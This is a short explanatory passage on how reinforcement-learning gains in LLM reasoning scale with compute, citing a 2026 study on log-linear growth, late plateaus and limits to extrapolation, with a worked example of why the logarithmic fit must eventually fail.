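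According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau typically appears only late, beyond most training budgets. Before that, accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and a formula with no ceiling fits as well as the S-shaped curve, with both explaining more than 99% of the variance on average. Their extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting in mathematics, but varied more in programming and planning, where training was noisier.

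The logarithmic formula has to fail eventually, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. If a pass rate of 50% rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of compute, it reaches 100% after ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original compute. We can't tell from the good fit over the measured range where growth will slow down.
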